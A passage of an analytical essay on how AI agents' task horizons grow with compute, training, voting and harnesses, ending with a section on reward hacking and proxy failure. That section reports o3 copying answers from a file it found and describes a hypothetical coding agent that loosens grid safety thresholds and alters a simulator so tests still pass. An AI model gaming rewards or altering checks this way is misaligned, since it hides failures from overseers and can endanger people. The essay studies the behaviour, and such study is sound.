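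Task lengths also depend on how familiar people are with the work. On five issues from METR's own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers. One issue required simple comments in ten files. The maintainers needed less than five minutes, and a contractor needed more than an hour and a half. The models failed in about 30 attempts. METR therefore advises reading a two-hour horizon as two hours of work by a new employee or freelancer who doesn't know the project.

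The work must also form a coherent whole. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems don't make a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could do them separately. METR's typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a new problem.

### From minutes to a work week

Horizons have grown quickly since 2019, when GPT-2 had a horizon of two seconds. The table gives later values. Those for o1 and o3 come from Kwa and colleagues, and those for the other models up to Claude Opus 4.6 come from *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026). For GPT-6 Astra, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites The Information's account of METR's latest results.

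| Model | Release | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 39 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 1 hour 50 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | about a work week |

These values don't all come from the same tasks. METR (2026) introduced a larger suite in January 2026 and used it to re-estimate the values for 14 models. The new values mostly fell within the old margins of error, but some changed noticeably. GPT-5's, for example, rose from about 2 hours 17 minutes to 3 hours.

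Kwa and colleagues found that horizons doubled about every seven months between 2019 and early 2025 (207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240). Growth seemed faster among the newest models, but they had only seven models from 2024 and 2025. Using the larger suite, METR estimated a doubling time of 89 days since 2024, before it corrected the fitting mistake that had inflated recent horizons. Faisal gives the latest figure as 3.6 months, or about 110 days. The exact rate is uncertain, but growth since 2024 has clearly been faster than the original seven-month trend.

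By early 2026, METR's task suite was almost too easy to measure the best agents. METR can estimate a 50% horizon only if an agent fails enough of the longer tasks, and Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest ones. Lee notes that the 95% interval for its horizon ran from 5 to 66 hours, too wide to tell whether the apparent jump from GPT-5.2 was real. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

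*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements on 20 November 2026. The new suite includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Time horizons continued to grow exponentially, but the models did worse on tasks that required judgement. For instance, METR asked them to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

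### Benchmark tasks and company work

OpenAI's own records suggest much shorter horizons on everyday research work. The Russian article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports how often coding agents completed tasks that the company's researchers gave them. The agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of tasks that would take four to eight hours, up from 13%. The 50% horizon on this work was therefore probably no more than three or four hours, less than a tenth of the work week reported for METR's tasks.

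Success also varied widely between tasks. The agents succeeded at 79% of jobs monitoring a model's training, but only 25% of jobs writing code to run models for users. OpenAI cautions that its researchers may have changed which tasks they delegated as the agents improved. If they began delegating harder work, the figures would understate the agents' progress.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data from OpenAI and Google to argue that METR's chart is a bad guide to real work. He finds that between June and October, OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success grew much more slowly than forecasts based on the chart predicted. This is a serious objection to using the chart to predict when AI will be able to do whole jobs. It matters less for comparing models, since OpenAI's agents also improved substantially on the company's own work. But if part of the growth is specific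 to tasks that a program can grade, its causes may be too.

### A model linking horizons to compute

Training compute has also grown exponentially since 2019. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, propose a model in which the growth of compute causes the growth of horizons. It starts from two assumptions. One is that the time horizon depends on "effective compute", which is training compute C multiplied by the efficiency of the training methods, A:

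horizon = F(A × C)

Doubling the efficiency of the methods has the same effect as doubling the compute. The model's only other assumption about the function F is that it is smooth.

The other assumption is that methods improve through experiments, which themselves need compute:

rate of change of A ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

where E is the compute spent on experiments, λ controls how much extra experiments help, and β controls how much harder new ideas become to find. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of A, which is proportional to E^λ / A^β. This rate can stay constant only if E^λ and A^β grow equally fast, so in the long run A grows λ/β times as fast as E.

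Let γ be the percentage increase in horizon from a 1% increase in effective compute. The growth rates then satisfy

growth of horizon = γ × (growth of C + growth of A)

If training and experiments each take a fixed share of a company's research compute, this becomes

growth of horizon = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of research compute

Compute and the horizon both grew at roughly constant rates from 2019 to 2025, so γ must have been constant as well. If γ stays constant, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the horizon, so the horizon's doubling time goes from seven months to fourteen.

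To test whether γ is constant, Whitfill and colleagues used the Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 families, whose members differ in training compute but use much the same methods. They measured horizons for Llama on METR's tasks, though less carefully than METR normally does, and inferred the rest from scores on other benchmarks. The relationship between training compute and horizon was close to a straight line on logarithmic scales, with a similar slope in each family. A single slope accounted for 91% of the variation in horizons within families, or 95% after adjusting for how efficiently each model's training divided compute between parameters and data.

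They estimate γ at about 0.45. At that value, ten times the training compute multiplies the horizon by about 2.8, and doubling the horizon with compute alone takes about 4.6 times as much. But the largest models fell somewhat below the line, which suggests that returns to compute may diminish. Whitfill and colleagues don't consider the evidence decisive, partly because it comes from only two model families.

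The history of both trends can't settle the matter either, because any two quantities that grow at steady rates will appear proportional, whether or not one causes the other.

One estimate of the effect of a slowdown uses OpenAI's forecasts of its compute spending, in which growth slows from about 2028. An agent with a one-month horizon at 50% success would then arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% success, the delay would be seven years, because more of the growth needed to reach a harder milestone would fall in the slower period. The delays would be even longer if returns to compute diminish.

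### Growth that the model doesn't explain

The model assumes that horizons grow at a constant rate, but later measurements suggest that growth has sped up. If horizons had kept doubling every seven months from o3's 110 minutes in April 2025, they would have reached a 40-hour week in late 2027. GPT-6 Astra apparently reached that length more than a year earlier, though on a different set of tasks. In the model, such a speed-up requires either faster growth in compute or a new source of progress.

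AI assistance in research is one possible source. The model leaves researchers' work out of its equation for progress, so it excludes a feedback loop in which AI improves its own training methods without more compute. Adding human researchers to the equation changes little, since halving compute growth would still cut horizon growth by about 45%. AI systems that do much of the research could change the result more.

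Some evidence suggests that AI is speeding up AI development at Anthropic. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* summarises an 11-week investigation in which METR found that scores on Anthropic's own capability index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI and was confident that faster scaling of training compute was not the cause.

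Outsiders can't check this conclusion properly. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR's statement about training compute also doesn't establish whether Anthropic ran more experiments, which Whitfill and colleagues' model would count as compute.

### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

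OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-5, both from 2025, are a natural test of whether training compute determines how good an agent is. GPT-5 was the better agent, yet Epoch AI estimates that it used less training compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI hasn't published the compute for either model. METR's record of its updates doesn't list a time horizon for GPT-4.5, so the difference between the two agents can't be expressed in hours of human work.

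If Epoch AI is right, more training compute doesn't guarantee a better agent. The comparison still fits Whitfill and colleagues' model, because improved methods could have given GPT-5 more effective compute from fewer operations. It provides little evidence about the effect of parameter count, since OpenAI hasn't disclosed either model's size.

The most likely explanation is a change in training. Before GPT-5 came out, Kwa and colleagues suggested that training for agency (reinforcement learning on tasks that take many actions) could explain why horizons had grown faster since 2024. Such training might lengthen horizons with less compute than further training on text would need. They also warned that the gains could be a one-time boost from the easiest improvements, after which growth would slow. But they thought agency training was more likely to speed up growth, and measurements since then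 have been consistent with that.

### How much growth size can account for

Of these comparisons, Llama 3.1 provides the most direct evidence about the effect of parameter count. Meta trained its 8-, 70- and 405-billion-parameter models on the same text, so training compute rose only because the models were bigger. Horizons rose too, which supports the claim that larger models make better agents. With a γ of 0.45, the largest model, which has about 50 times as many parameters as the smallest, would have a horizon about six times as long.

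The increase since GPT-4 is far greater, from 4 minutes to a 40-hour week, or 600-fold. At the same rate, achieving this through size alone would take more than a million times as many parameters. GPT-4 reportedly had 1.8 trillion parameters, and even the top of Li's range for GPT-5.5, 15 trillion, is only about eight times that, which would multiply the horizon by about 2.6.

Training compute can account for more. Whitfill and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that the compute used for leading models grows four- to fivefold each year, and they estimate that better methods contribute another factor of 3.5 a year. The table applies both rates to the three and a half years between GPT-4 and GPT-6 Astra, using 4.5 as the yearly growth factor for compute.

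| Source of growth | Increase in effective compute | Increase in horizon |
|---|---|---|
| More training compute | about 190 times | about 11 times |
| Better methods, at the estimated rate | about 80 times | about 7 times |
| Not explained by either | – | about 7 times |
| Total | – | about 600 times |

This division is very rough. The 95% interval for the yearly gain from better methods runs from about 2-fold to 37-fold, and a gain at the upper end would more than account for the unexplained part. The estimate of γ also comes from models without reasoning training, and METR changed its tasks during the period. Still, most of the 600-fold increase seems to have come from something other than the amount of training compute. Likely candidates are reasoning training, agency training, longer thinking and better harnesses.

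Trends before 2025 also suggest that parameter count was not the main cause of longer horizons. Between GPT-4 and o1, the horizon grew about tenfold, while Erdil estimates that the leading models shrank by about the same factor.

Size may still matter by increasing how much a model gains from training, an effect that a table of separate factors can't show. In Wu and colleagues' travel-planning experiment, reinforcement learning raised the largest model's success rate by more points than the smallest model's. If the same is true of much larger models, some of the improvement that appears to come from better training also depends on size.

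## Smaller systems that match trillion-parameter models

If better training explains much of the growth in time horizons, a well-trained small model might match a far larger one. Developers have also tried to make up for a model's small size by giving it repeated attempts at each step, more working time and a better harness.

### A 35-billion-parameter agent

In June 2026, a team at Shanghai AI Laboratory presented Agents-A1, a mixture-of-experts model with 35 billion parameters, about 3 billion of them active for each token. The team's paper, *Scaling the Horizon, Not the Parameters* (2026), claims that the model performs at the level of trillion-parameter models. The team built it by further training Alibaba's Qwen3.5-35B-A3B in three stages.

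In the first stage, the team collected about 100,000 records of agents at work, averaging 45,000 tokens each, and trained the model to imitate the agents' side of them. In a typical web-research task, the question describes something without naming it, and the agent has to follow a chain of linked pages to identify it. The team discarded search records that ended in a wrong answer, were very short or showed obvious guessing.

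This made the model much better at some tasks and worse at others. Its score on GAIA, a benchmark of questions for general assistants, rose from 59.8% to 95.2%. Its score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, fell from 47.4% to 41.6%. The team attributes the decline to a conflict between reasoning at length before a single answer and reasoning briefly between many tool calls.

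In the second stage, the team trained separate copies of the model as specialists in fields such as search, science, instruction following and tool use. The search specialist practised on about 2,000 questions that an earlier version had answered correctly on some attempts but not others. It earned reward for correct answers and lost some for repeating searches or going on too long. The tool-use specialist practised repeatedly on only 64 difficult tasks.

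The third stage combined the specialists' skills in one model. The model from the first stage attempted tasks from every field, and each field's specialist evaluated its text token by token. Training moved the model's probabilities for each next token closer to the specialist's. The model learned from its own attempts, including its mistakes, instead of copying finished attempts. Its score on Humanity's Last Exam recovered to 47.6%, about where it had started.

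### Scores against larger models

The team compared Agents-A1 with Kimi K2.6 (1 trillion parameters) and DeepSeek V4 Pro (1.6 trillion) on 16 benchmarks. Agents-A1 beat both on six, lost to both on seven and had mixed results on the other three. The table shows 12 of the 16 benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Kind of task | Agents-A1 | Kimi K2.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEAL-0 | Web research | 56.4 | 50.5 | 55.0 |
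| IFBench | Obeying precise instructions | 80.6 | 71.8 | 73.5 |
| MolBench-Bind | Comparing how strongly molecules bind | 56.8 | 21.6 | 37.8 |
| HiPhO | Physics olympiad problems | 46.4 | 41.1 | 38.7 |
| FrontierScience-Olympiad | Science olympiad problems | 79.0 | 73.0 | 76.0 |
| FrontierScience-Research | Research-level science problems | 40.0 | 17.9 | 13.3 |
| GAIA | Questions for a general assistant | 96.0 | 80.6 | 98.1 |
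| BrowseComp | Web research | 75.5 | 83.2 | 83.4 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | Expert-level questions | 47.6 | 54.0 | 48.2 |
| τ²-Bench | Customer service | 79.8 | 81.9 | 82.2 |
| SciCode | Scientific programming | 44.3 | 53.5 | 50.0 |
| MLE-Bench-Lite | Machine-learning competitions | 43.9 | 62.1 | 63.6 |

Three of the six wins, on HiPhO and the two FrontierScience tests, were unequal comparisons because Agents-A1 had tools and the larger models did not. The team's reason was that tools can worsen the performance of models not trained to use them. That hardly applies to Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, which both outscored Agents-A1 on Humanity's Last Exam with tools. Still, tools don't fully explain Agents-A1's scores, because the original Qwen model also had them and scored only 2.5% on FrontierScience-Research.

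Many of the benchmarks don't require long plans. IFBench, for instance, tests whether a single reply follows rules on things like length and keywords. MLE-Bench-Lite is probably the best test of long plans. The agent has 12 hours for each of 22 past machine-learning competitions, and its score is the share in which it would have won a medal. Agents-A1 averaged about 10 medals and each of the larger models about 14. The original Qwen model averaged about five, so the extra training helped. The team attributes the remaining gap to the difficulty of keeping a stable goal, remembering past decisions and not repeating experiments.

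### Larger teachers and independent tests

The specialists in the second stage were all versions of the same 35-billion-parameter model, so the third stage didn't need a larger teacher. But larger models may have supplied much of the training data. The search records came from what the team calls "strong models", and many of the science solutions came from another strong model. The paper doesn't name these models or give their sizes.

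The first stage, imitating these records, produced most of the improvement on several benchmarks. It accounts for 35.4 of the 36.2 points the model gained on GAIA and 13.6 of the 14.5 it gained on BrowseComp. The team might not have been able to train Agents-A1 without a trillion-parameter model, though people don't need one to run it.

No independent team appears to have replicated the results. Outsiders could try, because InternScience's *Agents-A1* page provides the model's weights and the developers have released their evaluation code. Ilm-Alan questioned the scores on the model-sharing site Hugging Face in *How does post-training Qwen3.5-35B produce better benchmark results than GPT5.5?*, and the developers replied that the test setup and harness mattered as much as the training. The scores SaylorTwift submitted to the site in *Add evaluation results* come from the developers' own table,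 so they are not a separate test.

The same model can score very differently in two setups, so replication matters. The official τ²-Bench score for the original Qwen model is 81.2%, but the Shanghai team measured 32.5%. If the official figure is right, the team's training slightly lowered the model's τ²-Bench score.

Larger models have also improved since the comparison. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) lists Kimi K3 at 91.2% on BrowseComp, about 16 points above Agents-A1. It also lists scores of 35.5% for a 30-billion-parameter model from the Indian developer Sarvam and 49.5% for Sarvam's 105-billion-parameter model. Agents-A1 outscored the larger Sarvam model by 26 points with a third of the parameters.

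### A million steps without an error

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) changed the software around a model instead of its training. Their system, MAKER, solved a 20-disk Towers of Hanoi puzzle, which takes at least 1,048,575 (2²⁰ − 1) moves. The player must move a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one.

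MAKER queries the model separately for each move. The prompt contains the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position, and the model outputs the next move and the resulting position. The prompt leaves out the rest of the history, so a long record of earlier mistakes can't reduce the model's accuracy the way it did in the running-sum task.

For each move, MAKER collects answers until one has k more votes than any other. Suppose that each vote is correct with probability p and that all the wrong votes agree with one another, which is the worst case. If the votes are independent, the correct answer wins with probability

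P = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p) / p)ᵏ)

If a model is right 99.9% of the time, the odds on each vote are 999 to 1 in favour of the correct answer. Swapping the correct and wrong votes in any sequence that puts the correct answer three ahead gives a sequence that puts the wrong answer three ahead. The original sequence has three more correct votes than wrong ones, so it is 999 × 999 × 999, or about a billion, times as likely as the swapped one. The table shows the effect on the whole puzzle.

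| Required lead (k) | Chance of a wrong move | Chance of solving the puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no voting) | 1 in a thousand | practically zero |
| 2 | 1 in a million | 35% |
| 3 | 1 in a billion | 99.9% |

A lead of three extends the 50% horizon from 693 steps to about 690 million. It requires at least three queries per move, so the puzzle takes more than 3 million queries. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the task's length, so a lead of four would be enough for a task about a thousand times longer.

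Meyerson and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini with a lead of three. The model made errors on roughly one move in a thousand. They also estimated the error rates of other models, including the trillion-parameter Kimi K2, and found that some relatively small models without reasoning training had rates similar to those of more advanced reasoning models. By their estimate, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, with 20 billion parameters, would have been the cheapest, but they found GPT-4.1 mini's online service more reliable.

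### Steps that voting can't correct

The arithmetic fails if the model keeps making the same mistake. MAKER discards very long or badly formatted answers, which are more likely to be wrong. Even so, move 10,241 needed 18 votes. In the published examples of wrong answers, the model misidentified the top disk on a peg and chose an illegal move. These answers gave the same move but described the resulting position in two different ways, so MAKER counted their votes separately.

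Such steps were more common on another puzzle. *LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) tested a similar voting method on Checkers Jumping, in which two rows of pieces must swap places by sliding and jumping. OpenAI's o4-mini solved the puzzle in 76% of attempts with 11 pieces on each side (143 moves), but in only 16% with 12 (168 moves). Most steps were easy, but the model got a few of them wrong more than half the time.

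Extra votes lower accuracy on a step where the model usually makes the same mistake. If the model is right 40% of the time and always makes the same mistake otherwise, requiring a lead of three votes reduces its chance of choosing correctly to 23%, and requiring a lead of ten reduces it to less than 2%. Pushkin and Abbé got better results by having the model work out the next eight moves whenever its votes disagreed, which gave it a chance to notice a problem. With this method, o4-mini solved the puzzle with 13 pieces in 76% of attempts. Different models also had trouble with different steps, so mixing models might help.

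### A plan known in advance

MAKER depends on a plan made in advance. The strategy in the prompt is to move the smallest disk clockwise on every other turn and, on the turns between, to make the only legal move that doesn't involve that disk. Each step therefore has one correct answer, which depends only on the current position and the previous move. The researchers decide what counts as a step, and the software can compare votes by checking whether they are identical.

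An agent repairing an online shop's checkout has no such list of steps. It has to find the fault before it knows which file to edit, and two good edits may look different, so exact voting would count them as different answers. If every voter follows a bad plan, voting only makes the system carry out that plan more reliably. Cognizant's *Shattering the Illusion* (2025), the company's own account of MAKER, describes its focus as "flawless execution of a known plan".

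Meyerson and colleagues have begun to remove this limit. They built a version in which models propose ways to divide a problem and vote on the proposals, and tested it on long multiplication. It solved every problem with five-digit numbers and about 95% of problems with six-digit numbers. But multiplication has a definite answer and well-known ways to divide the work, so it is much easier to plan than most office jobs.

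### How results improve over 12 hours

Agents can also accomplish more by working longer. In July 2026, researchers at ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, published *EdgeBench*, an analysis of about 38,000 hours of agent work on 134 tasks. The tasks include reconstructing a gravitational-wave signal from detector data, extending large programs and writing mathematical proofs that a computer can check. The researchers estimate that a human expert would need an average of 57 hours per task.

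Agents had at least 12 hours per task and could test their work as they went. They could also submit it to a hidden grader and use the feedback to improve it. The researchers recorded the best score so far and averaged it over all the tasks. For each of the five models they tested, the average followed a curve of the form

S(t) = S_max / (1 + (t_mid / t)^β)

where t is the time spent, S_max is the score the curve approaches in the long run, t_mid is the time it takes to reach half of that score, and β controls how steeply the score rises.

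A model that improves quickly at first may still end up with a lower score than a slower one. Suppose β is 1 for two hypothetical models. The first has a ceiling of 40 points and reaches half of it in 30 minutes, while the second has a ceiling of 70 and takes four hours to get halfway. After two hours the first leads by 32 points to 23, but after 12 hours the second leads by about 53 to 38.

The five real models showed no such reversal:

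| Model | 2 hours | 6 hours | 12 hours | Gain from 2 to 12 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39.0 | 48.1 | 51.3 | 12.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 36.8 | 44.5 | 48.4 | 11.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 29.7 | 36.5 | 39.3 | 9.6 |
| GLM-5.1 | 26.0 | 32.9 | 37.4 | 11.4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 23.3 | 29.0 | 31.0 | 7.7 |

The models that led after two hours still led after 12. GPT-5.4's lead over GLM-5.1 halved in that time, although problems with GPT-5.4's online service may have contributed. GPT-5.4 took 12 hours to reach the score that Opus 4.8 reached in two, so extra time could make up for a moderate difference between models. But despite its 1.6 trillion parameters, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored eight points lower after 12 hours than Opus 4.8 did after two.

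The curve fits the averages with an R² of at least 0.997 for every model. A close fit is partly expected, because the best score so far can never fall and averaging over 134 tasks smooths out sudden jumps. Several other S-shaped curves fitted almost as well. In a more demanding test, the curve fitted to only the first six and a half hours predicted the rest with a typical error of less than one point.

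The researchers propose that each solved part of a task makes related parts easier to solve. Progress is slow at first because there is little to build on, and slows again when little remains to be solved. Their model uses the logarithm of time because it assumes that harder parts require searching through many more possibilities. Scores on a single task can rise much less smoothly. In one 12-hour run on the gravitational-wave task, a GPT-5.5 agent made 224 submissions, and only 27 noticeably improved its best score.

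An agent that runs for longer also has more chances to succeed by luck. To measure this effect, the researchers gave Opus 4.8 either one continuous 12-hour run or six separate two-hour runs, and counted the best result. Over 17 tasks, the continuous runs averaged 43.0 points and the separate ones 36.1. Repeated short attempts were enough to get most of the score, but keeping earlier work and feedback added about seven points.

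### The same model in different harnesses

The ranking of the five models partly reflects the software and context windows they used. The GPT models ran in Codex and the others in Claude Code. Opus 4.8 had a context window of a million tokens, while the others had 200,000 to 256,000. When the researchers reduced Opus 4.8's window to 200,000 tokens on 42 of the tasks, its score fell by 5.8 points at two hours and 4.4 points at 12 hours. Its lead over GPT-5.5 on the full benchmark was smaller than either drop, so GPT-5.5 might have scored higher than Opus 4.8 with equal windows.

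*Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training* (2026) compared two whole harnesses for coding agents, SWE-agent and OpenHands. A 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model scored 21.9% in SWE-agent and 33.0% in OpenHands. A difference of 11 points is large enough to hide the effect of a bigger model or be mistaken for it. But a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model did worse in OpenHands than in SWE-agent, so neither harness is better for every model. This supports the view of Guo and colleagues that an agent's performance depends on how well the model and harness fit together.

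The choice of harness doesn't always matter so much. In *AgentCompass* (2026), a 397-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model's scores on coding benchmarks differed by only about one to two points between harnesses. Larger models may adapt more easily to unfamiliar software, but these two comparisons differed in more than model size. They used different harnesses and tests, and the 9-billion-parameter model hadn't yet had instruction tuning or training in tool use.

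Some harness features help a range of models. *MagTrace* (2026) tested four Claude models on finding information about magnetic materials in scientific papers, both with a single search and as a full agent that could keep searching. All four scored higher as full agents.

### What size may still add

Each substitute for size has worked under particular conditions. Search tools can supply facts that a small model hasn't stored, and voting can remove occasional errors when each step has a single correct answer. Training on good examples can make a small model perform as well as a large one on tasks similar to those examples. None of these results shows that the large model's extra parameters were useless, because its developers trained it differently. A direct test would be to train Kimi K2.6 in the same three stages as Agents-A1. Kimi K2.6 might well outperform Agents-A1 again, because larger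 models may gain more from such training, as they did in the travel-planning experiment.

The best evidence that larger models still have an advantage comes from MLE-Bench-Lite, where the agent spends hours choosing its own experiments and learning from the results. Both trillion-parameter models beat Agents-A1 there by about 18 to 20 points, although differences in training could account for some of the gap. Large models are also useful for producing the examples that smaller ones learn from.

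Kimi K2.6 activates about ten times as many parameters per token as Agents-A1, so with the same amount of computation Agents-A1 could write about ten times as much text or make several attempts at each task. The Shanghai team did not compare the models using equal amounts of computation. The extra text or attempts might narrow the gap on tasks where the agent can test its own work, but they would help less with mistakes that Agents-A1 makes every time.

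## Experiments on whether abler agents find more unintended solutions

Greater ability can raise or lower the number of unintended solutions. A more capable agent notices more loopholes, such as an answer key left in a folder, but it needs them less and may understand the request better.

Suppose that an agent tries the honest route first and looks for a loophole only if that fails. Then

rate of unintended solutions = chance that the honest route fails × chance that the agent finds a loophole × chance that it then uses it

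The table applies this to three imaginary agents.

| Agent | Honest route fails | Finds a loophole | Uses it | Unintended solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 80% | 10% | 50% | 4% |
| Middling | 50% | 60% | 50% | 15% |
| Strong | 10% | 95% | 50% | about 5% |

The rate rises and then falls, even though the strong agent finds almost every loophole. The fall depends on the tasks staying the same, but people tend to give stronger agents harder work. If the strong agent's honest attempts failed half the time too, its rate would be about 24%.

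Both halves of this argument have some support. *SpecBench* (2026), a test of coding agents, reports that stronger models' programs show a smaller gap between results on the tests the agent can see and results on hidden ones. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) found that models that almost never exploited loopholes on standard tasks did so more often on harder versions.

The formula doesn't account for agents that take the loophole first. One of Thaman's tasks is to find certain identifiers in a 50-megabyte log, which takes about eight tool calls. In one run, OpenAI's o3 listed the files in the task folder, noticed one that held the answers, and copied them out in two calls. When Thaman removed access to that file, o3 did the task honestly, so it had not needed the shortcut.

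For agents like this, the first factor drops out of the formula. The three imaginary agents would then have rates of 5%, 30% and about 48%, so the rate would keep rising with ability. Whether ability leads to more unintended solutions therefore depends heavily on whether able agents look for shortcuts before trying to do the work. It also depends on how likely they are to use a loophole once they have found it. A better understanding of the request could lower that likelihood, and training that rewards loopholes could raise it.

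### Why a proxy can fail under stronger optimisation

A proxy that works well as a guide for a weak agent can work badly for a strong one. This is a version of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being reliable once people make it a target.

In the simplest case, the proxy score is the true quality of a result plus some random noise. Picking the results with the highest scores then partly means picking the luckiest ones. If quality and noise are independent, follow normal distributions and both average zero, the expected quality of a result with proxy score x is

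x × Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(noise))

When the two variances are equal, a result that scores 2 points above average is only 1 point above average in true quality, but a higher score still means higher quality. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, point out that this kind of noise can't explain cases in which true quality falls as the proxy score rises.

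Optimising a proxy harder stops improving results on the true goal only if the link between the two weakens or reverses at the extremes. Gao and colleagues give the example of a proxy learned from answers in which the longer ones were always better. The proxy rewards length without limit, so an agent that optimises it hard will write answers far longer than any in the original data, at lengths where adding more no longer helps.

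Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) extend this reasoning in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, arguing that an agent that maximises a fixed reward for outcomes will tend to cause a catastrophe if it is capable enough. Their example is a coding agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid and earns reward for having few outages and passing simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them, then alters the simulator so that the tests still pass. A less competent agent could hardly do such damage, because the utility would reject its changes.

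Their main theorem sets a minimum on how much information about the designer's wishes a safe reward must contain. The designer doesn't know in advance which outcomes the agent will be able to bring about, so the reward has to pick out a safe one in each of a vast number of situations. Suppose one outcome in a thousand is safe, there is a one-in-a-million chance that the agent can bring about any given outcome, and the designer wants a 90% chance of a safe result. In a simple version of their model, the reward must then contain at least 8.5 million bits of this information.

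The theorem assumes that knowing the value of one outcome doesn't help predict the value of another. Marklund and colleagues relax this by sorting outcomes into groups whose members all have the same value, but the values of different groups remain unrelated. People's preferences are related much more widely, since someone who objects to one kind of blackout will object to most others. The theorem also assumes a fixed reward, whereas developers often change a reward when they notice a problem. Marklund and colleagues note that most known cases of reward hacking are benign and that designers can usually patch any particular loophole.

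They also prove a more hopeful result, which they call Goldilocks' law, that even a reward with little information can improve on the starting point if the agent's capabilities are limited enough. Together, the two results predict that true performance first rises with capability and then falls, which researchers can test on a small scale.

### Larger networks in four simulations

*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) reports the founding experiment on this question. Pan and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train small neural networks, not language models, in four simulations, in which the agent controls cars on a road, sets social-distancing rules during a COVID outbreak, gives insulin to a patient with diabetes, or plays the Atari game Riverraid. They trained the agents on deliberately flawed proxy rewards and then scored them on the true reward.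 The largest networks had 100 to 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest, depending on the simulation.

In one traffic simulation, cars join a busy highway from a ramp. The true objective is a short average commute, and the proxy is a high average speed. Higher average speeds usually mean shorter commutes. Smaller networks learned to merge the cars they controlled, which slowed the highway traffic slightly. Larger networks learned to stop those cars on the ramp so that they never merged.

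The larger networks did better on the proxy, average speed, by keeping cars on the ramp from merging. An example with invented numbers shows how this works. Suppose 20 cars are on a 3-kilometre stretch of highway and one is on the ramp. If the ramp car merges and travels at 20 metres per second while the others slow from 30 to 25, the average speed is 24.8 metres per second and the average journey takes about two minutes. If the ramp car stops instead, the others keep going at 30 and the average speed rises to 28.6. Those 20 journeys now take only 100 seconds each, but the ramp driver never arrives. If the simulation counts that journey as an hour, the average commute is nearly four and a half minutes.

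Pan and colleagues tested nine proxies. The table shows whether the true reward fell as the networks grew, and whether it fell suddenly.

| Simulation | Flaw in the proxy | True reward fell | Sudden shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalises acceleration too little | No | No |
| Traffic | Penalises lane changes too little | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Uses average speed instead of commute time | Yes | Yes |
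| Traffic | Measures speed only near the merge | Yes | Yes |
| COVID | Penalises harm to health too little | No | No |
| COVID | Ignores political cost | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Penalises jerky movement too little | No | No |
| Riverraid | Adds a penalty for shooting | No | No |
| Diabetes | Uses health risk instead of cost to the patient | Yes | No |

Four of the five declines were sudden. Agents below a certain size behaved acceptably, but larger ones adopted a different strategy, so a developer who had tested only the smaller networks would have had little warning. In most of the harmful cases, the proxy and the true reward still rose and fell together across an agent's runs, so a high correlation between them did not guarantee safety.

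The experimenters also varied capability in three ways that left network size alone:

- Longer training in Riverraid improved both rewards at first, but later the proxy reward kept rising while the true reward fell. This was the proxy that penalised jerky movement too little, which had done no harm when only size varied.
- Finer control over a car's acceleration left the proxy reward about the same and lowered the true reward.
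- More testing for infections gave the COVID agent a more accurate picture of the outbreak. The proxy reward barely changed, and the true reward fell slightly.

These results support the idea that several kinds of ability, not only model size, can lead an agent to exploit a flawed reward. But the researchers deliberately built in the flaws, so five failures out of nine can't be used to estimate how often this happens in practice.

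Some of the failures are also debatable. The larger COVID networks imposed restrictions early, which kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low. They scored worse only because the true reward counted the political damage of acting before the public could see an outbreak. The larger diabetes networks gave safer treatment that used more insulin, which is worse only for a patient who cares more about cost than risk. Many people would prefer the larger network in both cases, so the car stuck on the ramp is much clearer evidence of failure.

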